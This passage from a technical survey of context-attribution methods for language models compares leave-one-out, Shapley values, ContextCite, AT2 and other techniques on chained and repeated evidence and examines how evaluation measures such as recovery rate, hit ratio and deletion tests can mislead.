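Here *S* runs over all sets of passages that leave out *i*, and the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those passages come before *i*. The passages' values add up to the difference between the full prompt and the empty one.

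The fourth rule is the learned surrogate. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, drop each sentence with probability ½ in at least 32 runs and fit the linear model to the log-odds of the original response:

> log[*v*(*S*) / (1 − *v*(*S*))] ≈ *b* + Σ_{*i* ∈ *S*} *w*ᵢ

The weight *w*ᵢ is the score of sentence *i*. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets most of them to zero, which suits answers that depend on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough to fit the weights for a prompt of 98 sentences.

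### Three worked cases

Suppose the model gives the answer with probability 0.9 when it sees the full prompt.

In the first case, the answer depends on a chain of two passages, A and B. The probability of the answer is 0.9 with both passages, 0.1 with either alone, and 0 with neither. Leave-one-out gives A a score of 0.8, because removing A lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1. The Shapley value averages A's contribution over the two orders in which the passages can be added. A contributes 0.1 when it is added first and 0.8 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.45.

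In the second case, the repeated fact discussed earlier, the prompt contains A and a copy of A, and either is enough. Leave-one-out gives each a score of 0, and the Shapley value splits the 0.9 equally between them.

The third case is a chain whose second hop appears twice. The probability is 0.9 if the prompt contains A and at least one copy of B, and 0 otherwise. A adds 0.9 unless it comes before both copies of B, so it adds 0.9 in four of the six possible orders. Each copy of B adds 0.9 only when it comes after A and before the other copy, which happens in one of the six orders.

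| Case | Passage | Leave-one-out | Single-text | Shapley | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | A and B, each | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Repetition | A and its copy, each | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Chain with repeated second hop | A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.675 |
| | each copy of B | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.225 |

The last column gives an ordinary least-squares fit to the probabilities for every subset. ContextCite's weights would instead be in log-odds, and its penalty would shrink them.

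Every number in the table is correct. Leave-one-out measures necessity, single-text contribution measures sufficiency, and the Shapley value divides credit among the texts, so a disagreement between two of these methods isn't evidence that either has failed.

The Shapley value is 0.45 for every passage in both the chain and the repetition, although removing one passage nearly destroys the answer in the chain and has no effect in the repetition. Leave-one-out and single-text contribution together separate these cases, since leave-one-out is high and single-text contribution low in the chain, and the reverse is true in the repetition. In the third case, however, both methods give the copies of B a score of 0, the same as a distractor. An evaluator who counts the gold passages in the top two under leave-one-out would find A in first place, but noise would determine which of the remaining passages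 came second.

### Longer chains and more copies

Each passage's Shapley value shrinks as the chain gets longer. Suppose the model's score rises by 0.9 when all *k* required passages are present, and doesn't rise if any is missing. A passage then raises the score only when it is the last of the *k* to be added, which happens in 1/*k* of the orderings, so its Shapley value is 0.9/*k*. For a four-hop question, that is 0.225 per passage.

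Wang and colleagues regard this as dilution, because the orders in which a passage adds nothing pull its average down. TracLLM therefore averages only the largest increases, for example the top 20%. In the four-hop chain, each passage is added last in 25% of orders, so its score returns to 0.9. In the third case above, the score of each copy of B rises from 0.15 to 0.75. However, the scores no longer add up to the total, and the rule probably also raises the scores of irrelevant passages with noisy effects.

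ContextCite has a sampling problem with long chains. It keeps each sentence with probability one half, so all four sentences of a four-hop chain appear together in only about two of 32 runs. Five copies of a fact are all absent in about one run of 32, which may help explain why ContextCite trailed the leading methods in TracLLM's test with the same text inserted five times. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect a linear surrogate to fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest setting aside a few of the altered prompts and checking whether the weights predict the model's behavior on them.

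Other surrogates choose their altered prompts differently. Kernel SHAP fits a similar regression but gives the most weight to nearly empty and nearly full prompts, so its coefficients estimate Shapley values. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' comparison, removing the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest lowered the response's probability more than removing those Kernel SHAP ranked highest, especially when both methods had few runs. C-LIME, from *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025), removes only a few units at a time. This keeps most of a chain in place, but if a fact has more copies than the limit, no run removes all of them.

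Attributions also depend on whether they are measured in probabilities or log-odds. If the probability with neither passage in the first case were 1 in 730 instead of 0, the odds of the answer would be 1 to 729 with neither passage, 1 to 9 with one, and 9 to 1 with both, so each passage would multiply the odds by 81. In log-odds, the two contributions are equal and independent, and a linear model fits them exactly. In probabilities, whichever passage is added second appears to contribute about eight times as much as the first. Changing the scale can't make the contributions of repeated passages add up in this way, because the second copy adds nothing on any scale.

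### Copies in real documents

A RULER needle with a random value normally occurs once, but ordinary documents repeat facts. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, searched for copies of the required facts in long documents that mix text, charts and tables. For 19.5% of their test questions from the MMLongBench-Doc benchmark, a required fact also appeared outside the gold evidence. This is probably an undercount, because human reviewers found copies for 2 of 15 questions that the annotating language model had marked as having none.

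The researchers then masked the evidence for questions that a model had answered correctly. For Qwen3-4B, which received only text, 76% of answers on 25 questions with copies stayed correct when the researchers masked the gold region, and 20% stayed correct when they masked every known instance of the fact. Where the key value occurred only in the gold region, 11% stayed correct when that region was masked. Across the four models tested, 41% to 56% of the correct answers on questions with copies stayed correct when only the gold region was masked but became wrong when every known instance was masked. An evaluator using leave-one-out would have scored the gold region as unimportant in those cases.

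*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), a paper on shortening prompts, similarly reports that leave-one-out scored duplicated supporting sentences so low that its choice of sentences to keep became close to random.

One remedy is to treat all copies of a fact as a single unit and remove them together. In the third case above, leave-one-out would then give 0.9 to A and 0.9 to the pair of B passages. This requires finding the copies first, but software can do much of that. In a test on three models, automatic detection closed 78% of the gap between masking only the gold region and masking every annotated instance.

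Grouping doesn't show which copy the model read, and Yuan and colleagues point out that no combination of masks can.

### Facts the model remembers

A memorized fact affects leave-one-out the same way as a second copy of the fact in the prompt. If a model has memorized who succeeded Sam Nujoma, leave-one-out gives the passage about his successor a score of 0, even if the model used that passage.

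The Shapley value depends on whether the copy of B is in the prompt or in the model's memory. If the copy is in the prompt, B gets credit for the orders in which it is added before the copy. If the copy is in memory, it is present in every order, so B never adds anything and its Shapley value is also 0. If the model remembers the complete answer, every passage scores 0 under both methods. Removing copies together doesn't help either, because the evaluator can't remove the copy in the model's weights.

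Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested how well attribution scores distinguish answers a model remembered from answers it took from the text. They chose questions for which five retrieved passages contained the value in the model's answer, usually a date. They then replaced that value throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. As in Sun and colleagues' experiment, the new answer showed whether the model had relied on memory or on the passages. Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the models relied on memory in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases the researchers could classify.

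Leave-one-out barely distinguished the two groups, with an AUROC between 0.541 and 0.667. AUROC is the chance that a score puts a random pair, one from each group, in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. Repetition may have contributed, since retrieved passages on one topic often share facts, which lowers leave-one-out scores for answers that did come from the text.

Comparing the model's probabilities at the disputed token with and without passages did better, with a mean AUROC of 0.79. But Abbas and colleagues caution that even this comparison measures the model's knowledge rather than which information it used.

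### Learning which attention heads to trust

All the rules so far require new runs for each prompt. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, present AT2, which does the deletions in advance. AT2 starts from attention weights. Simply averaging them over all the attention heads works for some models and badly for others, probably because some heads track the relevant text and others don't. AT2 gives each head its own coefficient:

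> score of source *i* = Σ_h θ_h · *a*ᵢ_h

Here *a*ᵢ_h is head *h*'s attention to source *i* while the model generates the target span, and θ_h is the weight AT2 gives that head.

To learn the coefficients, the researchers made 32 versions of each of 2,000 training examples, each with a random half of the tokens masked. For each version, they added up the scores of the remaining tokens. They then adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between these sums and the log-odds of the original output. The coefficients are specific to one model but carry over to new prompts, so explaining a new response requires no masking.

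The comparison covered Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on four datasets, including HotpotQA, and a reasoning model on two others. AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite-style surrogates that made many deletions per prompt (the test used between 32 and 256). It consistently beat averaged attention and a gradient method. Training AT2 on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as training it on the task itself. On HotpotQA, keeping only AT2's highest-scoring passages improved the models' answers more than keeping those chosen by a surrogate with 32 deletions.

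These results show that AT2 can predict the effect of deleting text, which is what it is trained to do. We can learn less from them about how it handles repeated evidence. If the attention heads that AT2 weights heavily attend to one copy of a fact more than another, AT2 will rank that copy higher. The ranking may indicate which copy the model used, but deleting either copy can't confirm this, because the model answers equally well from the other.

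### What an explanation costs

The HotpotQA prompts that Cohen-Wang and colleagues sampled for ContextCite averaged 42 sentences. The number of model runs needed to explain one response at that length varies widely.

| Method | Runs for a 42-sentence prompt |
|---|---|
| Single-text contribution | 42, each on a very short prompt |
| Leave-one-out | 43 |
| Shapley value, exact | 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion |
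| Shapley value, sampled | about 42 for each random order |
| ContextCite | 32 or more |
| AT2 | less than the cost of one run, after training |

On a prompt this short, ContextCite needs almost as many runs as leave-one-out. The gap widens on longer prompts, because the number of runs ContextCite needs rises with the number of relevant sentences but only slowly with the total number of sentences. Some of the Wikipedia articles in the same study had over 800 sentences.

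AT2's training took about 64,000 runs, as many as explaining 2,000 responses with 32 deletions each. Training is worthwhile for a product that explains every answer, but an evaluator who explains 100 responses per dataset would need more runs to train AT2 than to use ContextCite, unless somebody had already published coefficients for the model.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, make leave-one-out itself cheaper by combining several shortcuts:

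- Caching: two prompts that differ only from the tenth sentence onward share everything before it, so the model can reuse its stored values for that part. This should halve the computation in theory and made it about 1.6 times faster in practice, with almost identical scores.
- Working from coarse to fine: the evaluator removes whole paragraphs first, keeps those with the highest scores, and tests single sentences only within them. On HotpotQA, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
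- Using a smaller model: an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scores the response that a 70-billion-parameter one wrote. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.94, which fell to 0.88 with a 1-billion-parameter model.

Together, these made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. For a given amount of computation, the results were closer to the large model's exact scores than those of the other methods tested. But the test used exact leave-one-out scores as the standard, so a method such as ContextCite, which estimates a different quantity, would score worse for every repeated fact it correctly credited.

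How well the coarse-to-fine shortcut works also depends on how the evidence is arranged. If two sentences in one paragraph repeat a fact, as in the second case above, their separate scores add up to 0 while the paragraph scores 0.9. If they form a chain, as in the first case, their scores add up to 1.6 while the paragraph again scores 0.9. If the repeated sentences are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs score 0, and the first stage may discard both. The smaller model may also have memorized fewer facts, so its scores may credit a passage that the large model didn't need.

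### Sentence scores in token-level tests

Removing tokens one at a time from a 32,000-token prompt takes 32,001 runs, while removing 25-token sentences one at a time takes 1,281. Researchers usually delete sentences from long prompts, partly because this takes fewer runs and partly because words depend on their neighbors more than sentences do. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran ContextCite on single words, its weights predicted the effects of random deletions less well than they had for sentences. Monteiro Paes and colleagues score sentences first and split only the most important ones into phrases and words.

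*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that attributing an answer to whole sentences can be too coarse for someone who wants the source of a single number or name. Its method calculates exact Shapley values for tokens with a manageable amount of computation by replacing the language model with a simpler predictor. This predictor finds the stored pieces of the prompt that are most similar to the current context and predicts the next token by a vote among them. The values are exact for that predictor, but they may not describe the language model.

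Many tests on these benchmarks, including the recovery rate used by Pan and colleagues, score tokens. A method that scores sentences has to spread each score over the sentence's tokens first, and either way of doing this can cost it points:

- Dividing the score by length penalizes long evidence. A 30-token gold sentence with a score of 0.6 gets 0.02 per token and ranks below a 4-token distractor with a score of 0.1, which gets 0.025.
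- Giving every token the full score creates ties. If the token budget runs out in the middle of a sentence, the tokens that make the cut are arbitrary.

A deletion test that removes only a few tokens at a time puts sentence-level methods at a greater disadvantage. A token-level method can rank a needle's seven digits first, but with a sentence-level method the test may remove "One of the special magic numbers" before it reaches any of the digits. Evidence recovery can favor sentence-level methods because the gold evidence is usually the whole sentence, so a method that correctly highlights only the key and the digits is counted as missing the other words.

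Results in *DeltaTrace* suggest that perturbation methods do badly partly for reasons other than token-level scoring. On a RULER task with two keys, scored by token, the paper's perturbation baseline recovered 39% of the evidence and FlashTrace recovered 46%. On HotpotQA, where the test ranked whole sentences, the baseline selected every supporting fact in 35% of examples and FlashTrace did so in 75%. The gap was wider with sentence-level scoring, but the comparison is rough because the tasks and budgets also differ. An evaluator can check whether token-level scoring puts perturbation methods at a disadvantage on a single task by also scoring every method by sentence, using the sum of the token scores in each sentence.

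## Scoring an explanation against known evidence

An evaluator who knows where the gold evidence is can check how much of an attribution's highest-scored text is gold evidence, without running the model again. But the result depends on the measure used, and it is hard to interpret without knowing what a random ranking and the best possible ranking would score. On one published needle task, all six methods tested scored worse than a random ranking would.

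### Four measures

The recovery rate that Pan and colleagues report is the share of gold tokens that fall within the top 10% of prompt tokens:

> recovery rate = (gold tokens selected) / (all gold tokens)

They describe the recovery rate as a direct measure of precision, but its formula is recall. The top 10% of a 1,024-token prompt is 102 tokens. If those include every token of a single 20-token needle, the method scores 100%, although only about 20% of the tokens it selected are gold.

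The precision and recall that Wang and colleagues reported for the top five passages work for any number *K*. If *h* of the top *K* passages are gold and the prompt has *G* gold passages in total, then

> precision at *K* = *h* / *K*
>
> recall at *K* = *h* / *G*

Full-support recall scores an example 1 if the selected sentences include every supporting fact and 0 otherwise. To select sentences on HotpotQA, *DeltaTrace* ranks them by the sum of their positive token scores, then takes them in order for as long as they fit within 30% of the passage tokens. The measure suits multi-hop questions because a reader needs every supporting fact to follow the reasoning. It is also the strictest measure when the model skipped a hop, since an explanation that correctly leaves out the unused fact scores 0.

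The hit ratio depends on the size of the scores as well as their order:

> hit ratio = (score on relevant text) / (total score)

If a method produces negative scores, the evaluator must first decide how to handle them, for example by setting them to zero, and this choice affects the ratio.

### One attribution, four results

Suppose a prompt for the Namibia question has ten passages of 20 tokens each, and the two gold passages are about Pohamba and Nujoma. Suppose also that an attribution method gives 30% of its total score to the Pohamba passage, 12% to a distractor and 10% to the Nujoma passage. The other seven distractors share the remaining 48%, with no more than 9% each. Each passage's score is split evenly among its tokens.

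With a 10% budget, the method selects 20 tokens, which make up the Pohamba passage, so it recovers 20 of the 40 gold tokens. A 20% budget adds a distractor passage, and a 30% budget adds the second gold passage.

| Measure | This attribution | Random ranking | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate, 10% budget | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Precision at 2 | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| Recall at 2 | 50% | 20% | 100% |
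| Full-support recall, 30% budget | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| Hit ratio | 40% | 20% | 100% |

For the hit ratio, the "random" figure comes from giving every token the same score. For full-support recall, choosing three passages at random would score about 7%, because 8 of the 120 possible sets of three contain both gold passages.

The 50% recovery rate in the first row is a perfect result because the budget has room for only half the evidence. In the next two rows, a higher rate was possible. Someone who read only the recovery rate might blame the method for missing half the evidence in the first row.

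### Chance and ceiling

A random ranking puts each gold token in the top 10% with a probability of 10%, so the expected recovery rate is 10% however many gold tokens there are. The ceiling does depend on their number. If gold tokens make up a share *g* of the input, then at a 10% budget

> ceiling = the smaller of 1 and 0.1 / *g*

Suppose a 1,024-token prompt contains eight needles of 20 tokens each, for a total of 160 gold tokens, or 15.6% of the input. The budget allows only 102 tokens, so even a perfect method would recover only about 64% of the gold tokens. With two or four needles of the same length, it could recover all of them.

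Larger budgets raise both reference points. *DeltaTrace* uses budgets of 10%, 10%, 20% and 30% for its four variable-tracking tasks and averages the results. A random ranking would average 17.5%, so the perturbation baseline's 30.0% is a weaker result than the same score would be at a 10% budget.

A random ranking is much less likely to succeed when a measure requires several facts at once. At a 30% budget, it finds both of two supporting facts about 9% of the time (0.3²) and all of three about 3% of the time. Most of the HotpotQA results in *DeltaTrace* are far above this. AttnLRP selected every supporting fact in 42 of 48 examples, while IFR and *DeltaTrace*'s own method each did so in 41. A difference of one example can't establish which method is better.

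### Eight needles and six scores below chance

One needle task in Pan and colleagues' comparison requires the model to retrieve the values of eight keys at once from a 1,024-token prompt. Besides FlashTrace, IFR and AttnLRP, they tested three methods that change the text and measure the effect on the output: leave-one-out (listed as "Perturbation"), REAGENT and context length probing (CLP). REAGENT replaces words with plausible alternatives from another model. CLP measures how the model's prediction changes as more of the text is provided.

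The table gives recovery rates in percent. The last column is a related task in which eight needles share one key.

| Method | 2 keys | 4 keys | 8 keys | 1 key, 8 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 39.1 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| REAGENT | 24.4 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| CLP | 39.9 | 8.6 | 0.8 | 7.3 |
| IFR | 47.1 | 32.8 | 1.2 | 17.9 |
| AttnLRP | 21.5 | 20.4 | 7.6 | 15.9 |
| FlashTrace | 48.3 | 41.3 | 7.5 | 20.4 |

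With eight keys, every method scores below the 10% that a random ranking would get. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this, because with 100 examples the average score of a random ranking would typically vary by about one percentage point for 20-token sentences, and by less for tokens. The limited budget doesn't explain it either, because it lowers the best possible score to about 64% without lowering the score expected by chance.

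The problem extends beyond this column. Across all eleven tasks in the comparison, 23 of the 66 recovery rates are below 10%, and 20 of those come from the three methods that change the text.

A method can score below chance only if it ranks other tokens above the needles more often than a random ranking would. Some of those tokens may come from the question. Pan and colleagues describe the ranked input as the original user prompt, which would include the question and instructions as well as the passage. A question that names eight keys is long, and the model needs those names to answer, so a method could describe the model well by ranking them highly and still score below chance. If, hypothetically, question and instruction tokens took 90 of the 102 places, at most 12 of 160 gold tokens could fit in the rest, for a recovery rate of 7.5%.

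The task in the last column of the table also has eight needles, but its question names only one key. All six methods do better on it, which is consistent with this explanation.

Tied scores may also have contributed, since Pan and colleagues applied the three text-changing methods to whole sentences and gave every token its sentence's score. But IFR scores individual tokens and still recovered only 1.2%, so ties can't be the only cause.

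Another possible explanation is that averaging diluted the needles' scores. For the baselines, Pan and colleagues explained each output token separately and averaged the results. A needle that gets all the credit for its own number then gets only about an eighth of the credit for the whole answer, while instruction words that affect all eight numbers keep their full share. But dilution should affect the task with one key and eight values in much the same way, so it doesn't easily explain the difference between the last two columns.

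*DeltaTrace* partly tests the question hypothesis. It rescored the same examples, keeping the original choice of tokens for the needle tasks but ranking only the tokens in the passage body for variable tracking. On the needle tasks with eight keys, the six methods again scored between 0.5% and 7.7%. On the variable tracking task with three chains of two links, still at a 10% budget, the perturbation baseline rose from 6% to 27%. IFR rose from 14% to 81%, overtaking FlashTrace, which barely changed, from 70% to 72%. The two papers' procedures may differ in other ways, but we would expect these results if question and instruction tokens had been displacing evidence tokens in some methods' rankings.

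An evaluator could settle the matter for the eight-key task using the stored attribution scores:

- Remove the question and instructions from the ranking, set the budget at 10% of the remaining tokens, and score the methods again.
- Break ties at random many times and report the average.
- Count how many of the top places go to the needles, the filler, the question and the instructions.

If recovery rises well above 10% after the first step, the question and instructions were the cause. If it changes mainly after the second, ties were the cause. If it stays below 10% after both, the methods rank the needles below ordinary filler, or the gold labels are in the wrong place. A random baseline wouldn't detect misplaced labels, because it gets about 10% wherever the labels are. To check the labels, the evaluator has to print the text at the labeled positions and read it.

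*DeltaTrace*'s own method recovered 13.6% on the eight-key task. Assuming the illustrative ceiling of 64%, that is about 7% of the way from chance to a perfect score. It is the best result of the seven methods, but it hardly shows that the method can locate eight needles.

### Most of the score on distractors

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the hit ratio to test existing attribution methods on long prompts in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS, 2025). They hid a message in unrelated text. The message said that the password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin", and the prompt ended by asking for the password. They first checked that the model answered correctly, then applied each method to the answer token and scaled the scores to sum to 1. They counted the system prompt (the opening instructions), the message and the question as relevant, and everything else as distractor text.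 They repeated the test with the message at depths from 10% to 90% of the text.

Zhang and colleagues tested seven existing methods on LLaMA-2-7B. Two use gradients: GradNorm takes the gradient's size, and Input × Grad multiplies the gradient by the token's numerical representation. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values by sampling, and TDD tracks how each token changes the model's distribution over possible next words. AtMan weakens attention to a token instead of deleting it. The other two are AT2 and attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights through the layers. The table gives hit ratios in percent for all of these except attention rollout, which appears only in their plot. It also includes their proposed method, ABO, and a reference that scores all tokens equally.

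| Method | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| GradNorm | 11.5 | 8.2 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Input × Grad | 12.2 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| TDD | 15.6 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7 | 14.8 | 9.9 | 5.2 |
| AtMan | 19.9 | 16.7 | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| AT2 | 21.2 | 18.3 | 12.3 | 6.6 |
| ABO | 41.8 | 31.7 | 25.5 | 18.8 |

Zhang and colleagues ran 10,000-token prompts on two other models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The best existing method, AT2, had hit ratios of 5.6% and 5.0%, so every existing method put more than 94% of its score on distractors. They conclude that widely used attribution tools can be actively misleading on long prompts.

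That conclusion depends on how people use the scores. The hit ratio can fall as the prompt gets longer even when a method distinguishes relevant tokens from distractors equally well. Suppose a method gives each of 72 relevant tokens a score of 1 and each distractor token a score of 0.05. In a 1,000-token prompt, the scores of the 928 distractors add up to about 46, and the hit ratio is 61%. In a 10,000-token prompt, the scores of the 9,928 distractors add up to about 496, and the hit ratio is 13%. All the relevant tokens still rank first, so recovery at a 10% budget is 100% in both cases.

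AT2's hit ratio on Mistral-7B-Instruct also fell, from 20.4% at 1,000 tokens to 5.6% at 10,000, but the equal-score reference fell faster, from 7.2% to 0.7%. The average relevant token scored about 3 times as high as the average distractor token in the short prompt and about 8 times as high in the long one. Relative to the reference, AT2 improved with length, while Input × Grad on LLaMA-2-7B ended up slightly below it.

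Thousands of tiny scores on irrelevant text may not affect a user who reads only the ten highest-scored sentences, but they could badly mislead someone who adds up scores by document to find which source mattered most, since a long irrelevant document can accumulate a higher total score than a short relevant one. The misplaced scores are also not always tiny or evenly spread. In a heat map of AT2's scores on a 1,000-token prompt, Zhang and colleagues found considerable weight on common function words and punctuation in the filler.

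### Do distractors have no influence?

The test relies on distractors having no causal influence on the output, so that any score they receive is an error. This is probably close to true of their content, since replacing an essay about Maine with one about notebooks should rarely change the password the model outputs.

The mere presence of filler can affect the answer. Attention weights over the available text add up to 1, so thousands of filler tokens can take weight away from the needle. Hsieh and colleagues' results on RULER show that models fail more often when the filler is longer. When the model answers correctly, the effect may be small but need not be zero, so a method that detects it isn't making a mistake. Much of this influence should work against the answer, in which case a signed method would give the distractors negative scores. An evaluator who takes absolute values would count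 these scores as misplaced credit.

The evaluator can test the premise on each prompt. They replace the filler with different filler of the same length and measure the change in the answer's log-probability, then shorten or remove the filler and measure it again. If the probability changes only when the filler is removed, the filler influences the answer regardless of its topic. The evaluator can then compare the size of that influence with the share of the score each method gives to distractors.

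The definition of relevant text causes a separate problem because it includes the system prompt and the question as well as the secret message. In the 1,000-token prompts for LLaMA-2-7B, about 75 tokens count as relevant, and only about a quarter of them belong to the secret message. A method that put its whole score on the prompt's last words, "Your answer is:", would have a hit ratio of 100% without finding the password. Reporting the secret message's share separately would show whether a high ratio comes from locating the evidence or from favoring text near the end.

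### Attention bias optimization

Zhang and colleagues developed their own method after an experiment with contradictory needles. They put three passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin", in one prompt and found that models consistently preferred the first. They then added a positive bias to the model's attention scores for the second message. As the bias grew, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer switched from the first password to the second.

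Attention bias optimization (ABO) looks for the biases that would make the model's actual output more likely. It gives each input token *i* a number α*ᵢ* and adds it to every attention score for that token, in all heads and layers. A bias of 1 multiplies the token's attention weight by about 2.7 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. ABO then adjusts the biases over 50 to 200 steps to minimize

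> −log *p*(*y* | *x*, α) + λ Σᵢ σ(α*ᵢ*)

The first term is smaller when the output *y* is more probable. The second term penalizes each bias, where σ maps the bias to the range from 0 to 1 and λ sets how strong the penalty is. A token should therefore keep a high bias only if attending to it helps produce the output. The final biases are the attribution scores.

ABO had the highest hit ratio in every combination of model and length. At 10,000 tokens, it reached 15.4% on both models, almost three times AT2's figure. About 85% of the score still fell on distractors. ABO's results were a few points lower when the password had several tokens.

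A pruning experiment on 2WikiMultiHopQA compared ABO and AT2 without relying on the hit ratio. The researchers removed the lowest-scored tokens and let the model answer from the rest. With 95% of the tokens removed, Qwen3-14B answered 51.2% of the questions correctly using ABO's selection and 36.2% using AT2's. With half removed, the two were nearly equal, at 81.7% and 81.2%. ABO therefore ranks useful text better when few tokens are kept, in addition to giving that text a larger share of its score.

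ABO's scores, though, indicate where extra attention would make the output more likely, which may differ from where the model's attention was useful in the original run. A sentence that received little attention in that run could get a high score because more attention to it would have helped. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that results vary between runs and that optimizing the biases for each example takes a lot of computation.

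### Finding the needle without the model

A method can score well on all four measures without using any information about the model. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) describes needle retrieval as a copy-and-paste operation, in which certain attention heads pick out a token in the needle as the model writes the same token. Searching the prompt for the text of the answer will find the same place.

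Evaluators can therefore include a string-matching baseline. It scores each sentence by how many of the answer's strings it contains and how many of the question's less common words it shares. The evaluator applies the same budget and measures to it as to the real methods. The benchmarks' designs suggest what this baseline would find:

| Task | Text that contains an answer string | Text that resembles the question | Gold evidence that both may miss |
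|---|---|---|---|
| RULER needles | every needle asked for | every needle asked for | none |
| Variable tracking | every assignment in the chain | the first assignment | none |
| MuSiQue, two hops | usually the last paragraph | often the first paragraph | often none |
| MuSiQue, three or four hops | usually the last paragraph | often an opening paragraph | paragraphs in between |
| MoreHopQA | often none | often the first paragraph | the paragraph with the value to be changed |

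In variable tracking, the correct answer lists every variable in the chain, and each assignment contains at least one of those names, so a text search finds VAR LMB = QXT as easily as it finds the first link. This result may be surprising, since the task is supposed to test whether a method can follow a chain.

On MuSiQue, string matching is less precise because the distractors also resemble the steps of the question. Even so, the similarity baseline in the TracLLM experiments performed about as well as ContextCite on inserted text. If an attribution method does no better than string matching, its score is weak evidence that it detects anything about the model. The method may still be faithful. When a model copies a number that occurs once, the matching sentence is the correct explanation, so the benchmark can't distinguish a faithful method from string matching.

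Needles also stand out from their surroundings. A program could find a sentence about magic numbers in an essay on startups by looking for the least typical sentence. RULER's harder multi-key tasks prevent this by filling the haystack with similar needles.

Some needle tests make it harder to match the question to the needle. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts needles from NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions share few words with the needle, so the model has to infer the connection between them. For instance, the needle might place a character beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might ask who has been to Paris. Searching for the question's words fails, but searching for the character's name from the answer still finds the needle.

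In the same adaptation, needle position can affect an explanation's score. With one needle, the researchers insert it at the start, a third of the way in, two thirds of the way in or at the end. With two, they always put the main needle in the middle and move only the other one, so an attribution method that favors the middle of a prompt would get credit for the main needle every time. Reporting scores separately for each depth would reveal this bias, as would comparing against a baseline that ranks tokens by position alone.

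### The right number from the wrong sentence

An earlier experiment shows that a low score against known evidence can expose a fault in the model. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) adapted relevance propagation to Mamba, an architecture that carries information forward in a running memory instead of using attention. They hid a passkey at eleven depths among repeated sentences about grass, sky and mountains, in prompts of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.

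They then checked whether the two highest-scored tokens fell inside the needle. They chose two because the top token was usually just before the token the model was writing, and the second was usually the evidence. With so few tokens selected, a random ranking would almost never succeed.

In one prompt, the passkey was 6300, and the filler included the sentence "Pass the key to room 6300." The model wrote the correct passkey, but according to the explanation, its last part, "300", came from the sentence about the room. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues treat this as a case where the model got the right answer from the wrong evidence, which retrieval accuracy can't detect.

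The same result would count as an error by the attribution method under Pan and colleagues' recovery rate. String matching can't show which source the model used, because the number appears in both places. The evaluator could change the room number and measure the probability of "300" again. If the probability falls, the model was using that sentence. If it stays the same, the test is inconclusive, because the model could still copy the number from the needle.

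## Scoring an explanation by deleting what it points to

A deletion test can score an explanation without gold evidence labels. Math problems and most documents that people ask models about lack these labels, and even where they exist, the model may not have used the labeled text. The evaluator removes or masks the text that the explanation scores highest, gives the model the altered prompt, and measures how far the probability of its original output falls. A large fall after little text is removed or masked suggests that the model depended on that text.

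Deletion tests include the model's behavior in the score, which evidence recovery doesn't do. But the most common deletion test can give a perfect score to an explanation that misses one hop of a two-hop chain, and every deletion test depends on how the model reacts to prompts with text removed.

### The measures

Let *f*(*S*) be the model's probability for its output when the prompt contains the question and the text *S*. Let *N* be the full text and *E* the part that the explanation selects. Then

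> comprehensiveness = *f*(*N*) − *f*(*N* without *E*)
>
> sufficiency = *f*(*N*) − *f*(*E*)

A good explanation scores high on comprehensiveness, because deleting the selected text lowers the model's confidence in its output, and low on sufficiency, because the selected text alone preserves that confidence. Some researchers instead report sufficiency as the share of confidence that remains, so that higher is better. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, average each measure over four budgets, with the selected text making up 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the input.

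Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed a test without a fixed budget, originally for images, in *RISE* (2018). The evaluator deletes the input in steps, starting with the highest-scored part, until nothing is left. If *f*ₖ is the model's score after step *k* of *n*, then

> RISE deletion = (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ) / *n*

The deletion test measures roughly the area under the curve of the model's score as parts of the input are removed, so a lower result is better. A matching insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the parts in the same order, so a higher result is better.

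RISE depends only on the order of the parts. As Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, point out, adding a constant to every score leaves RISE unchanged, even though it spreads credit over irrelevant input. Their alternative, Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), compares the model's remaining score with *a*ₖ, the share of the total attribution that remains on undeleted text:

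> MAS deletion = RISE deletion + (1/*n*) Σₖ |*f*ₖ − *a*ₖ|

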